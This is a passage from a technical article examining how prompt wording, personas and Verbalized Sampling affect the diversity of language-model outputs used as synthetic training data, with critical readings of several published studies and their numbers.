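NVIDIA has also used the software to vary only the wording of a prompt, so that a student learns to ignore such differences. *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, an NVIDIA developer note from May 2026, reports that the accuracy of early Nemotron models changed by up to 15 percentage points depending on how a question was phrased. In one example, a model scored 82% with "Select the best answer" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?"

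The pipeline for multiple-choice questions starts from five hand-written opening lines, such as "Choose the correct answer from the options below", and ten hand-written answer formats, such as putting the letter in double brackets. Together they make 50 combinations. For each new prompt, the program picks one of these and draws a value on six axes:

- sentence type (3 values)
- tone (5)
- strictness (3)
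- verbosity (3)
- subject area (3)
- the order of the opening line, the question and the format instruction (8)

The six axes give 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 3,240 combinations, or 162,000 with the 50 starting points. NVIDIA generated 1,000 prompts, which cover at most 0.6% of them but are enough for every individual value to appear many times. Each of the eight orders, for example, should occur about 125 times.

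A language model paraphrases the opening line and the format instruction, assembles the prompt, and then judges whether the prompt is coherent and enforces the right format. Between 15% and 20% of the prompts fail at least one check. NVIDIA's example code uses the same model to write and judge the prompts, but Greco and colleagues recommend using separate models where possible, because a model may overlook its own mistakes.

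The program then adds the prompts to existing training questions. On average, 25% of the questions get one standard wording, which NVIDIA calls canonical, and 75% get a random wording from the pool. NVIDIA reports that too many varied prompts made the model worse at the standard format, and too few left it sensitive to wording.

This procedure varies the form of the request and the voice of the person asking, but keeps the topic, difficulty and correct answer fixed. If it works, different prompts lead to the same answer, so its success would not show that varied prompts make a generator's texts more varied.

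Greco and colleagues report that the method roughly halved the sensitivity of Nemotron 3 Nano to wording on four benchmarks in science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) measures this sensitivity by averaging the model's accuracy for each wording over eight runs, then taking the standard deviation of those averages, which is roughly how far they typically lie from their mean. Averages of 74%, 78% and 82%, for example, would have a standard deviation of 4 points. The finished model's standard deviations on the four benchmarks were between 0.41 and 0.83 points, so wording had little effect on its overall accuracy.

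It is less certain how much of this stability came from the varied prompts. Greco and colleagues don't report the model's earlier scores or a matched training run without the new prompts. The sensitivity appendix in *Nemotron 3 Nano* compares the finished model with two models from other developers. GPT-OSS 20B was more sensitive on all four benchmarks, but Qwen3-30B was less sensitive on two of them, scoring 0.31 to Nemotron's 0.41 in general knowledge and 0.51 to 0.77 in mathematics. NVIDIA reported the twofold fall for its own method, and other changes in training may have contributed to it.

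## Why different prompts can end in the same answer

NVIDIA varied the wording of its prompts so that the student model would learn to give the same answer however the prompt was worded. A developer who varies personas usually wants different answers, but the generator may still give the same one.

### Variety within a prompt and between prompts

Entropy, written H, measures in bits how hard an outcome is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A random choice among 1,000 equally likely personas has log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of them. If X is the prompt and Y is the output, then

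H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y)

H(Y) is the total variety of the outputs. H(Y|X) is the variety within a prompt, which is how much the outputs vary when the developer sends the same prompt many times, averaged over all prompts. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the variety between prompts, or how much knowing the prompt helps to predict the output. Raising the temperature mainly increases H(Y|X), while personas are supposed to increase I(X;Y).

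The second term can't exceed the entropy of the prompts or that of the outputs. Suppose a developer requests stories with 1,000 equally likely personas, and every story belongs to one of four types. The type has an entropy of at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so at most 2 of the personas' 10 bits can affect it. The term can reach 2 bits only if the four types are equally common. If 700 personas always lead to one type and 100 to each of the others, it is 1.36 bits. A bank of a billion personas would raise the entropy of the prompts to 30 bits, but the limit would still be 2 bits.

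The limit applies only to the feature the developer counts. Names, jobs and settings can differ in all 1,000 stories, so the full texts may have far more than 2 bits of entropy. Whether this extra variety is useful depends on what the student should learn from the stories.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, directly measured how much the answers to a single prompt vary. They gave GPT-4o personas resembling American survey respondents and asked it opinion questions with five possible answers. They repeated each pairing of persona and question 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, and for 57% of the pairings GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. The average entropy of the answers was 9% of the maximum, or about 0.2 bits out of 2.3.

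Since answers to the same prompt varied so little, nearly all the variety would have to come from differences between personas. The team used 100 personas for each question and compared the answers with those of real respondents in Pew surveys. On average, 46% of the model's answers would have had to change for the two distributions to match. Personas copied from the respondents who had answered each question did no better, at 48%, so a more accurate mix of people didn't make up for the missing variety.

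### From a slight preference to near certainty

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose typicality bias as an explanation. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters share these tendencies, preference training will reward typical answers even when they are no more useful than unusual ones.

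Zhang and colleagues express this as a formula for the reward, the score that training tries to raise:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, and r_true is the answer's real usefulness. π_ref is the probability that the base model (the model before fine-tuning) assigns to the answer. It measures typicality because the base model was trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text. The weight α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

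The usual form of preference training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. A small β lets them move further. Researchers already knew the solution to this problem: the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Inserting the biased reward turns the typicality term into another power of π_ref, and ε cancels:

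π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which increases the most typical answer's share. For one-word answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/γ.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a public data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability was usually also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5.

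This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but α may also reflect some real quality, because the clearer of two equally correct answers may also be more typical. The team found a similar tendency in four other preference data sets, where the base model gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in 54% to 62% of pairs. That test didn't hold correctness constant, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one of the four sets.

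### An accountant, a detective and a river

Suppose the prompt is "Complete with one word: time is a ...", and the base model answers "river" 50% of the time, "thief" 30% and "teacher" 20%. Suppose also that all three answers are equally good and each is a single token. With α = 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, γ is 6.7.

With this α, a rater choosing between "river" and "thief" would pick "river" only 57% of the time. Training to the optimum turns this slight preference into near certainty. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raised to the power 6.7 and rescaled to sum to 1, become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. The variety of answers within the prompt falls from 1.49 bits to 0.22.

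Now the developer adds a persona. An overworked accountant persona might make "thief" a little more likely in the base model, while a burglary detective persona might make it the most likely word.

| Persona | Base model: river / thief / teacher | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 30% / 20% | 97% / 3% / 0.2% |
| Overworked accountant | 45% / 35% / 20% | 84% / 16% / 0.4% |
| Burglary detective | 30% / 50% / 20% | 3% / 97% / 0.2% |

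The accountant prompt still produces a river 84% of the time, whereas the detective prompt almost always produces a thief. If half the prompts name the accountant and half have no persona, the prompt carries only 0.04 bits of information about the word. Replacing the accountant with the detective raises this to 0.80 bits. In the base model, the figure for the detective is only 0.04 bits, so sharpening can increase the variety between prompts even as it reduces total variety.

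A persona therefore has a large effect when it changes which answer ranks first, and often a small one otherwise. A few hundred personas that change the most typical answer may be more useful for training data than a million that don't.

Jang and colleagues found that some changes to a prompt vary a persona's answers far more than others. They kept the persona fixed but varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the persona's place in the prompt. This raised the entropy of a persona's repeated answers by about 0.6 bits, while changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words raised it by less than 0.01. The share of answers that would have to change to match the Pew surveys fell from 46% to 36%. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety wasn't just noise. Jang and colleagues don't know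 why reordering the options can change an otherwise fixed answer.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 97% figure depends heavily on β. If β were 1 instead of 0.1, γ would be 1.57 and the shares would be 59%, 27% and 14%, so the answers would hardly collapse. The formula also describes the best possible result of training, which a real training run may not reach.

The example's result also depends on the assumption that both answers are equally useful. If "thief" were just good enough to win 58% of comparisons between equally typical answers, it would become as common as "river". With a small β, preference training amplifies any slight advantage, whether in typicality or quality. Typicality decides the outcome only when the answers are nearly equal in quality, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be common in creative writing.

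The scale of α is also a problem, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer but the team fitted α to the average per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer such as "river". For an answer of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so γ would be 1 + 0.57/(100 × 0.1), or about 1.06. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would then become 51%, 30% and 19%. The HelpSteer estimate is therefore evidence that the bias exists, but it can't show that the bias is strong enough to make long answers collapse.

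Sharpening also never completely removes an answer that had some probability in the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same general solution and proves this property, which it describes as avoiding mode collapse. But "teacher" would still turn up only about once in 500 attempts.

### Other causes of the collapse

Several experiments have found large losses of diversity before preference training begins, so typicality bias in preference data cannot be the only cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of training, collecting 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring diversity by embedding similarity. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and only 4 percentage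 points more in preference training. A version trained on broader data lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 points in preference training.

Some of this loss of diversity is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

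The step-by-step version was trained on answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this made its own answers more uniform. Typicality bias could still have contributed indirectly if preference training had already narrowed the range of those two models' answers. The comparison with the broader data doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because training on the broader data started from the step-by-step version after its supervised fine-tuning.

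Jang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. They asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, then calculated the share of answers that would have to change to match those probabilities. For OLMo 2, this share was 24% in the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after preference training and 44% after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. For Mistral-7B, whose published training included no reinforcement learning from human feedback, it rose from 20% to 45%.

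In their main experiment on training stages, Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by Tulu 3 70B as one minus the average embedding similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference training. More than half of the diversity was lost before preference training, which then removed about half of the rest. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The stage at which diversity is lost seems to depend on the model and its data.

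Reinforcement learning may cause some of the collapse even without biased raters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only resists this pressure. The size of the effect evidently varies, since versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the base model's diversity in tests by Karouzos and colleagues.

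Zhang and colleagues accept that other causes exist, including the rigid templates used for chat, but call typicality bias a fundamental cause. A direct test would train one model on preference data that contains the bias and another on the same data with the bias removed. Without such a test, typicality bias is well supported as one cause, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### Asking for five answers with their probabilities

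Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training, which they call Verbalized Sampling. The developer asks the model to "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for one joke. One version tells the model to include only answers with a stated probability below a limit such as 10%, and lowering the limit makes the answers more varied.

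The argument is that a collapsed model still gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for five gets the most typical list, which contains five different jokes. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the list includes weights that could match those of the base model. The proof shows that a weighted list can represent the base model's distribution, but it assumes that the model's stated weights are accurate.

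There is some evidence that a model can give probabilities for its answers that are close to how often those answers appear in web text. Claude 4 Sonnet listed American states with probabilities, and researchers compared the averages over ten trials with how often each state appeared in RedPajama, a collection of web pages. The KL divergence was only 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept on a simple task.

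The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. Verbalized Sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting. In one example, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same one each time, about a car that got a flat tire by running over a fork in the road. With Verbalized Sampling, it told five different jokes.

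The paper also reports that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompting. Both figures come from one model, Tulu 3 70B, writing poems after preference training.

Much of the improvement often comes from asking for a list, with or without probabilities:

| Measure (higher is better) | One answer at a time | List of answers | List with probabilities |
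|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of GPT-4.1's stories | 19.0% | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Diversity of GPT-4.1's jokes | 27.0% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Diversity of poems, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Share of valid answers found, such as the names of US states | 10% | 64% | 67% |

The probabilities mattered most for the poems, but they also helped in a simulation of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. The model playing the potential donor received a persona based on a real participant, and the team compared the simulated donations with the real ones. The personas alone did not produce a realistic range of donations. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.39 with ordinary prompting, 0.29 with lists and 0.20 to 0.25 with Verbalized Sampling.

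The added variety sometimes reduced quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the judge, scored GPT-4.1's stories at 59.7 out of 100 with ordinary prompting and 54.5 with Verbalized Sampling. A variant in which the user requests further sets of five in the same conversation scored 58.9. Larger models gained more diversity from the method and lost less quality. Accuracy on factual questions didn't fall, and models still refused more than 97% of harmful requests.

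Asking for a list doesn't remove the need for varied prompts either. If a model were as collapsed as the proof assumes, 2,000 identical requests for five maths problems would return the same five problems each time. Real models vary their answers more, but a developer who needs 10,000 problems still has reason to vary the topic or the persona between requests.

### A thousand maths problems

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Verbalized Sampling produces better training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths problems using each prompting method. Qwen3-32B wrote all the solutions, so the methods differed only in how the problems were generated. The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on each set and tested them on three maths benchmarks.

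| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| One problem at a time | 30.6% |
| One at a time, after step-by-step reasoning | 33.7% |
| Lists of problems | 34.3% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized Sampling, with further requests in the same conversation | 37.5% |

On average, the students did worse after training on problems written one at a time than before training, which the team attributes to mode collapse. Results varied widely, however. With GPT-4.1's problems, the largest gap was for Qwen3-4B, which fell from 40.7% to 34.5% after training on problems written one at a time and rose to 45.5% with Verbalized Sampling.

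These results suggest that more varied problems make better training data, but they don't prove that variety caused the improvement. Asking for several problems with probabilities may also have changed their difficulty or the share with a valid solution. The reported averages have no margins of error, so the 1.8-point lead over plain lists is uncertain. The experiment didn't include persona prompts, so a developer can't use it to choose between the two methods.

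In a smaller experiment, the team asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to school maths problems, which can teach a student model what to avoid. With an ordinary prompt, only 34% of the solutions were wrong, and most of those repeated the same mistake. With the best variant of Verbalized Sampling, 89% were wrong. Adding 1,000 of these wrong solutions to 1,000 correct ones raised a student model's accuracy from 34.1% to 36.8%, whereas adding wrong solutions from plain lists lowered it to 33.4%.

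### Later tests of the remedy

*Verbalized Sampling* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The same year, Jang and colleagues partly replicated its central result. They asked GPT-4o, without any personas, to estimate the probability of each answer the American public would give to 100 survey questions. On average, 22% of the estimated distribution would have to change to match the Pew results, compared with 46% for the answers of 100 separate personas. Verbalized Sampling performed about as well as this method on those questions.

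The replication concerns survey answers with five options, and it produces probabilities rather than training text. A developer could still use the result by asking the generator once for a story's possible plots and their probabilities, then having a program draw a plot for each prompt. The program would then make the random choice instead of the model, as in the pipelines that draw attributes before any text is written. Jang and colleagues warn that the stated probabilities may be less accurate for groups that the training data cover poorly, and that nobody can check them without real data on the group.

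Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that lost diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, without changing the training. But they tested this by turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which restored almost no diversity. They didn't ask the model for lists or probabilities, so their experiment doesn't contradict the partial recovery that Zhang and colleagues measured in Tulu 3.

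## Measurements of the generated text

If preference training sharpens a generator's answers as described above, many personas should barely change the answer. Several teams, starting with the one that built Persona Hub, have tested this by comparing the generated texts.

### Similar personas, less similar problems

Ge and colleagues took 100 pairs of personas at each of three cosine similarities: about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They generated one maths problem for each persona at temperature 0, so differences between two problems came from the personas and not from chance.

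More similar personas tended to produce more similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the personas. The problems were more alike when the prompt also required them to be about finance and probability. A further test used personas with a similarity of 0.9, the threshold of the persona bank's duplicate filter, and most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 gave similar results.

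This is good evidence that personas change the text of a problem, but weaker evidence that they change the mathematics. For a persona interested in language and social interaction, the generator wrote a problem in which eight people sit around a table ten feet across and the solver must find how far apart they are along its edge. A problem about a caterer seating eight wedding guests at the same table would have the same answer, 10π/8 or about 3.9 feet, but an embedding model would represent it differently because the topic changed from linguistics to catering.

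The gap between the two similarities is also hard to interpret. Persona descriptions and maths problems are different kinds of text, so a cosine of 0.7 may not mean the same degree of likeness in both.

### From 100 pairs to a billion problems

From these results, Ge and colleagues conclude that Persona Hub can ensure diversity "even at a billion scale". A sample of 100 pairs is too small to support that conclusion. If 3% of all pairs at some level of similarity were near-copies, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so even a sample with no near-copies leaves a rate of almost 3% possible.

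A far lower rate of near-copies would matter in a set of a billion problems, because each problem forms a pair with about a billion others. If one pair in a billion were a near-copy, each problem would have one near-copy on average. If the copies fell at random, about 63% of the problems would have at least one. To rule out that rate by random sampling, one would have to draw about three billion pairs and find no near-copies.

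The true rate is probably well below 3%, because the team chose pairs of personas with a set degree of similarity, and two personas drawn at random are likely to have less in common. But dissimilar personas can also lead to the same problem. For example, a nurse and a carpenter might both get a question about compound interest. There are so many dissimilar pairs that even very rare matches add up. A better check is to search the whole collection for each problem's nearest neighbour, as Yin and colleagues did for the 30,000 instructions in PiKa.

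### Five measures of repetition

Ge and colleagues compared personas with other personas. To find out what personas add, a researcher also needs texts written without them. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, made that comparison. This is the published version, from the Findings of the conference EMNLP, of their preprint on synthetic prompts and data. Lexical diversity is variety of wording, and four of their five measures concern wording or grammar:

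- The compression ratio is the size of a file divided by its size after compression. Compression programs shorten repeated strings, so repetitive text has a higher ratio. At a ratio of 2.5, the file shrinks to 40% of its size.
- The grammar ratio does the same for parts of speech. "The old sailor watched the tide" and "A tired nurse opened a window" have no words in common, but both run article, adjective, noun, verb, article, noun.
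- The n-gram diversity score covers sequences of one, two, three and four words. It adds up the share of distinct sequences at each length, so the maximum is 4. "The cat saw the dog" scores 3.8, because only four of its five words are distinct but all of its longer sequences are.
- Self-repetition measures how much different texts reuse the same long sequences of words.
- The homogenisation score is meant to capture meaning. For each pair of texts, a language model matches the words of one with their closest counterparts in the other and scores how close they are.

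A higher n-gram score means more variety. On the other four measures, lower is more varied.

### Prompts written from personas

Kambhatla and colleagues first compared two sets of instructions written by people, Dolly and No Robots, with two sets that models had written from Persona Hub personas. One of the latter came from Persona Hub itself and the other from Tülu 3, an open recipe for training assistants. Their preprint gives these scores:

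| Instructions | Compression ratio | Grammar ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (people) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (people) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

The instructions written from personas did worse on every measure, which is clear evidence that a bank of personas doesn't reproduce the variety of real users' wording. The personas may still have helped, because the comparison doesn't include instructions that the same models wrote without personas, and those might have been even more repetitive.

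### Answers with and without a persona

The second experiment did include a condition without personas. Kambhatla and colleagues took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly and 100 personas from Persona Hub. They made a short version of each persona by keeping only its first clause, so "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". The models had to answer from the persona's point of view, so each persona described the answerer.

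In half of the conditions, the prompt also set a word limit based on the length of the answer a person had written, because longer texts tend to score as more repetitive and models usually write more than people do. To score the persona conditions, the researchers paired the 100 prompts with personas at random and calculated each measure over the resulting 100 answers. They did this 100 times (three times for the homogenisation score, which is slower to compute) and averaged the results.

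| Model and condition | Compression ratio | Grammar ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no persona | 2.77 | 5.73 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama, short persona | 2.71 | 5.41 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 0.58 |
| Llama, detailed persona | 2.71 | 5.38 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama, no persona, word limit | 2.57 | 5.16 | 3.08 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
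| Llama, short persona, word limit | 2.51 | 5.06 | 3.09 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama, detailed persona, word limit | 2.51 | 5.04 | 3.08 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, short persona | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, detailed persona | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, no persona, word limit | 2.29 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
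| DeepSeek, short persona, word limit | 2.24 | 4.78 | 3.37 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek, detailed persona, word limit | 2.20 | 4.71 | 3.38 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Adding detail to the personas made little difference. For Llama, the compression ratio was 2.71 with or without the detail, and for DeepSeek the detailed personas improved it from 2.30 to 2.27. Detailed personas also seemed to give a wider range of reading levels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

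The word limit alone increased the diversity of Llama's output more than any persona did, and for DeepSeek it had about the same effect as the personas or a larger one. Some of that gain is probably an artefact, because short texts have less room for repetition. A word limit doesn't help a developer who needs long texts, but the result shows how much a comparison of diversity can depend on length, even when the researcher wants to measure something else.

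Personas helped DeepSeek more than Llama. Without a word limit, DeepSeek's answers improved on all four measures of wording and grammar. Llama's improved on the two compression ratios but got slightly worse on n-gram diversity and clearly worse on self-repetition, which rose from 1.89 to 2.50. This may be because answers written in a persona share stock openings. In the paper's sample answers, Llama twice began its travel advice with "As a PR manager".

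Kambhatla and colleagues say in the abstract of the published paper that personas increase lexical diversity "particularly in larger models". DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, and the Llama model has 70 billion. But the preprint's results for two smaller Llama models don't fit this pattern. Detailed personas lowered the compression ratio by 0.12 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.14 for the 8-billion one and only 0.06 for the 70-billion one. The difference between Llama and DeepSeek may therefore come from their training rather than their size.

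Personas did not improve either model's homogenisation score, the only one of the five measures meant to capture meaning. Even with no persona and no word limit, DeepSeek's answers scored as more varied than people's on compression ratio (2.36 versus 2.51) and n-gram diversity (3.15 versus 3.03), which is a reason for caution about what such measures capture.

### One answer to each of 100 prompts

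Each score in this experiment covers 100 answers to 100 different prompts. The prompts ask about unrelated subjects, so the answers vary with or without personas. If personas doubled the number of ideas a model could produce for each prompt, the score might hardly change, because the set would still contain only one answer per prompt. The scores therefore don't measure how much the answers to a single prompt vary, which a developer who sends one prompt ten thousand times needs to know.

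The sample answers suggest that the effect varies from prompt to prompt. When asked for day trips near San Francisco, DeepSeek recommended Napa Valley and Muir Woods with no persona, as a PR manager, and as a PR manager for influencers, although the last answer presented them as places to film. Llama recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles from San Francisco, in all three cases.

Another prompt asked what the writer would do if aliens gave them the ability to solve any problem on earth. With no persona, DeepSeek wrote about disease, hunger and the climate, and its response as "an academic" was much the same. As an academic who specialises in the clothing of particular periods, it wrote about the damage done by fast fashion. Here the extra detail did change the idea, probably because it suggested a different problem.

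Kambhatla and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's answers under detailed and short personas and found that the answers were more alike when the prompt was longer (a rank correlation of 0.36). They think detailed instructions override the persona. Ge and colleagues' maths problems fit this explanation, since they also became more alike when the prompt specified finance and probability.

### Comments from simulated users

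Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, found larger gains. They had models write hostile comments in Reddit discussions to test moderation software. A program made each persona by randomly pairing a user profile with a strategy. The profile gave a short biography, interests and favourite forums. The strategy, such as provoking people with a sensitive topic, came with examples. Without a persona, the model worked from the discussion alone. Each model wrote 3,000 comments.

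The researchers used four measures of how varied the comments were. Self-BLEU is the extent to which a comment's word sequences also occur in the other comments, so a lower score means more varied comments. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The other two measures are the number of distinct words and the entropy of the types into which GPT-4o sorted the comments.

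| Model | Persona | Self-BLEU | Type-token ratio | Distinct words | Entropy of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | No | 3.877 | 0.039 | 4,044 | 2.251 |
| | Yes | 1.699 | 0.051 | 6,776 | 2.699 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | No | 1.750 | 0.065 | 4,394 | 2.596 |
| | Yes | 1.208 | 0.076 | 6,890 | 2.765 |
| GPT-4o | No | 2.259 | 0.078 | 4,707 | 2.485 |
| | Yes | 1.522 | 0.066 | 6,902 | 2.766 |

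Personas increased variety in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the other, GPT-4o's type-token ratio fell, although Lee and colleagues write that the ratio rose for all the models.

Length explains at least part of that fall, because longer texts repeat common words more often, which tends to lower the ratio. If both measures cover the same words, dividing the number of distinct words by the ratio gives the total number of words, which rose from about 60,000 to 105,000 for GPT-4o. Longer texts also contain more distinct words, so the larger vocabulary is partly an effect of length too. Llama's results are stronger evidence of more varied wording, because its vocabulary grew by 68% and its ratio rose, while its total number of words rose by only about 28%.

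In a second setting, with four categories of abuse as the strategies, GPT-4o's ratio fell from 0.367 without personas to 0.056 with them. GPT-4o often refused when it had no persona, and its 152 distinct words imply a total of only about 400 words. Almost any set of comments would have a larger vocabulary, so this comparison mainly shows that personas reduced refusals.

### Why the two experiments differ

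The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that personas usually vary the wording, and they differ mostly on how much.

The tasks probably account for some of the difference. A comment in an online discussion can be about almost anything, and the commenter's interests can suggest a subject. For example, in a discussion of Korean pop stars' usernames, a simulated military history enthusiast brought up North Korean hackers. A question about day trips has a much narrower range of sensible answers.

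The baselines differ as well. Lee and colleagues included a strategy with each persona but none in the baseline. Telling a model which type of comment to write increases the entropy of the types, as would filling a slot in the prompt with a randomly drawn attribute, so the increase doesn't measure what a description of a person adds. Lee and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.7, while Kambhatla and colleagues used 1, and the lower temperature may have made the baseline more repetitive.

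The measures also cover different things. Vocabulary and self-BLEU over 3,000 comments can reflect every new hobby or forum that a profile introduces. Personas made no difference to the homogenisation score of Kambhatla and colleagues' answers, and the table above has no equivalent measure.

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on the spread of answers to a single prompt. GPT-4o wrote 100 comments in each of three discussions, and the researchers plotted the comments' embeddings in two dimensions using t-SNE. Without personas, the comments in each discussion formed a tight cluster. With either the profile or the strategy alone, they spread out. This suggests that profiles add some variety of their own, but t-SNE doesn't preserve distances, so the plot can't show how much.

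### A poet who avoids clichés

Schaeffer and colleagues measured many answers to the same prompt and tried to count the ideas in them. Fifteen models each wrote 50 metaphors about each of 12 topics, first with a plain prompt and then with five reworded ones. One of the reworded prompts described the model as a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés".

The poet prompt greatly increased the spread of the embeddings, measured by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. Effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all 15 models together. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the prompt with the largest gain also produced the shortest answers.

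The number of ideas changed much less. A language model assigned each metaphor to a core idea, and the researchers calculated the effective number of ideas, which is 4 if four ideas are equally common and lower if one of the four dominates. It rose from 3.34 to 3.99, but the increase was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% of the metaphors that the model could classify to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of metaphors it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and some of those may have expressed new ideas.

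The spread of embeddings can nearly triple without a clear rise in the number of ideas. The experiment is also weak evidence about a bank of personas, because every model received the same poet persona. The instruction to avoid clichés, rather than the persona, may explain the result. A prompt with no persona and an instruction to consider what most models would write and then do something else gave almost the same number of ideas (3.97).

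### Would several generators help?

A developer could also send the same prompts to several generators. In *Artificial Hivemind* (NeurIPS 2025), Jiang and colleagues tested how much variety this might add. They selected 100 of their 26,070 open-ended queries, and people confirmed that each had many acceptable answers. They ran more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25.

The finding that each model repeats itself, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, seems robust. Schaeffer and colleagues got an average of 0.805 with different models and their own metaphor prompts. Between models, Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases shared whole phrases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about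 success and wealth. Paraphrasing a query didn't reliably prevent such overlaps.

The lower end of that range, an average similarity of 0.71 between two models, is compatible with the models expressing different ideas. As described earlier, answers to the same prompt that express different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.82 is harder to explain that way.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each query, took the 50 that were most alike, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the count would be 1 if every model gave separate answers, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The models' answers therefore overlap, but still differ somewhat from one model to another.

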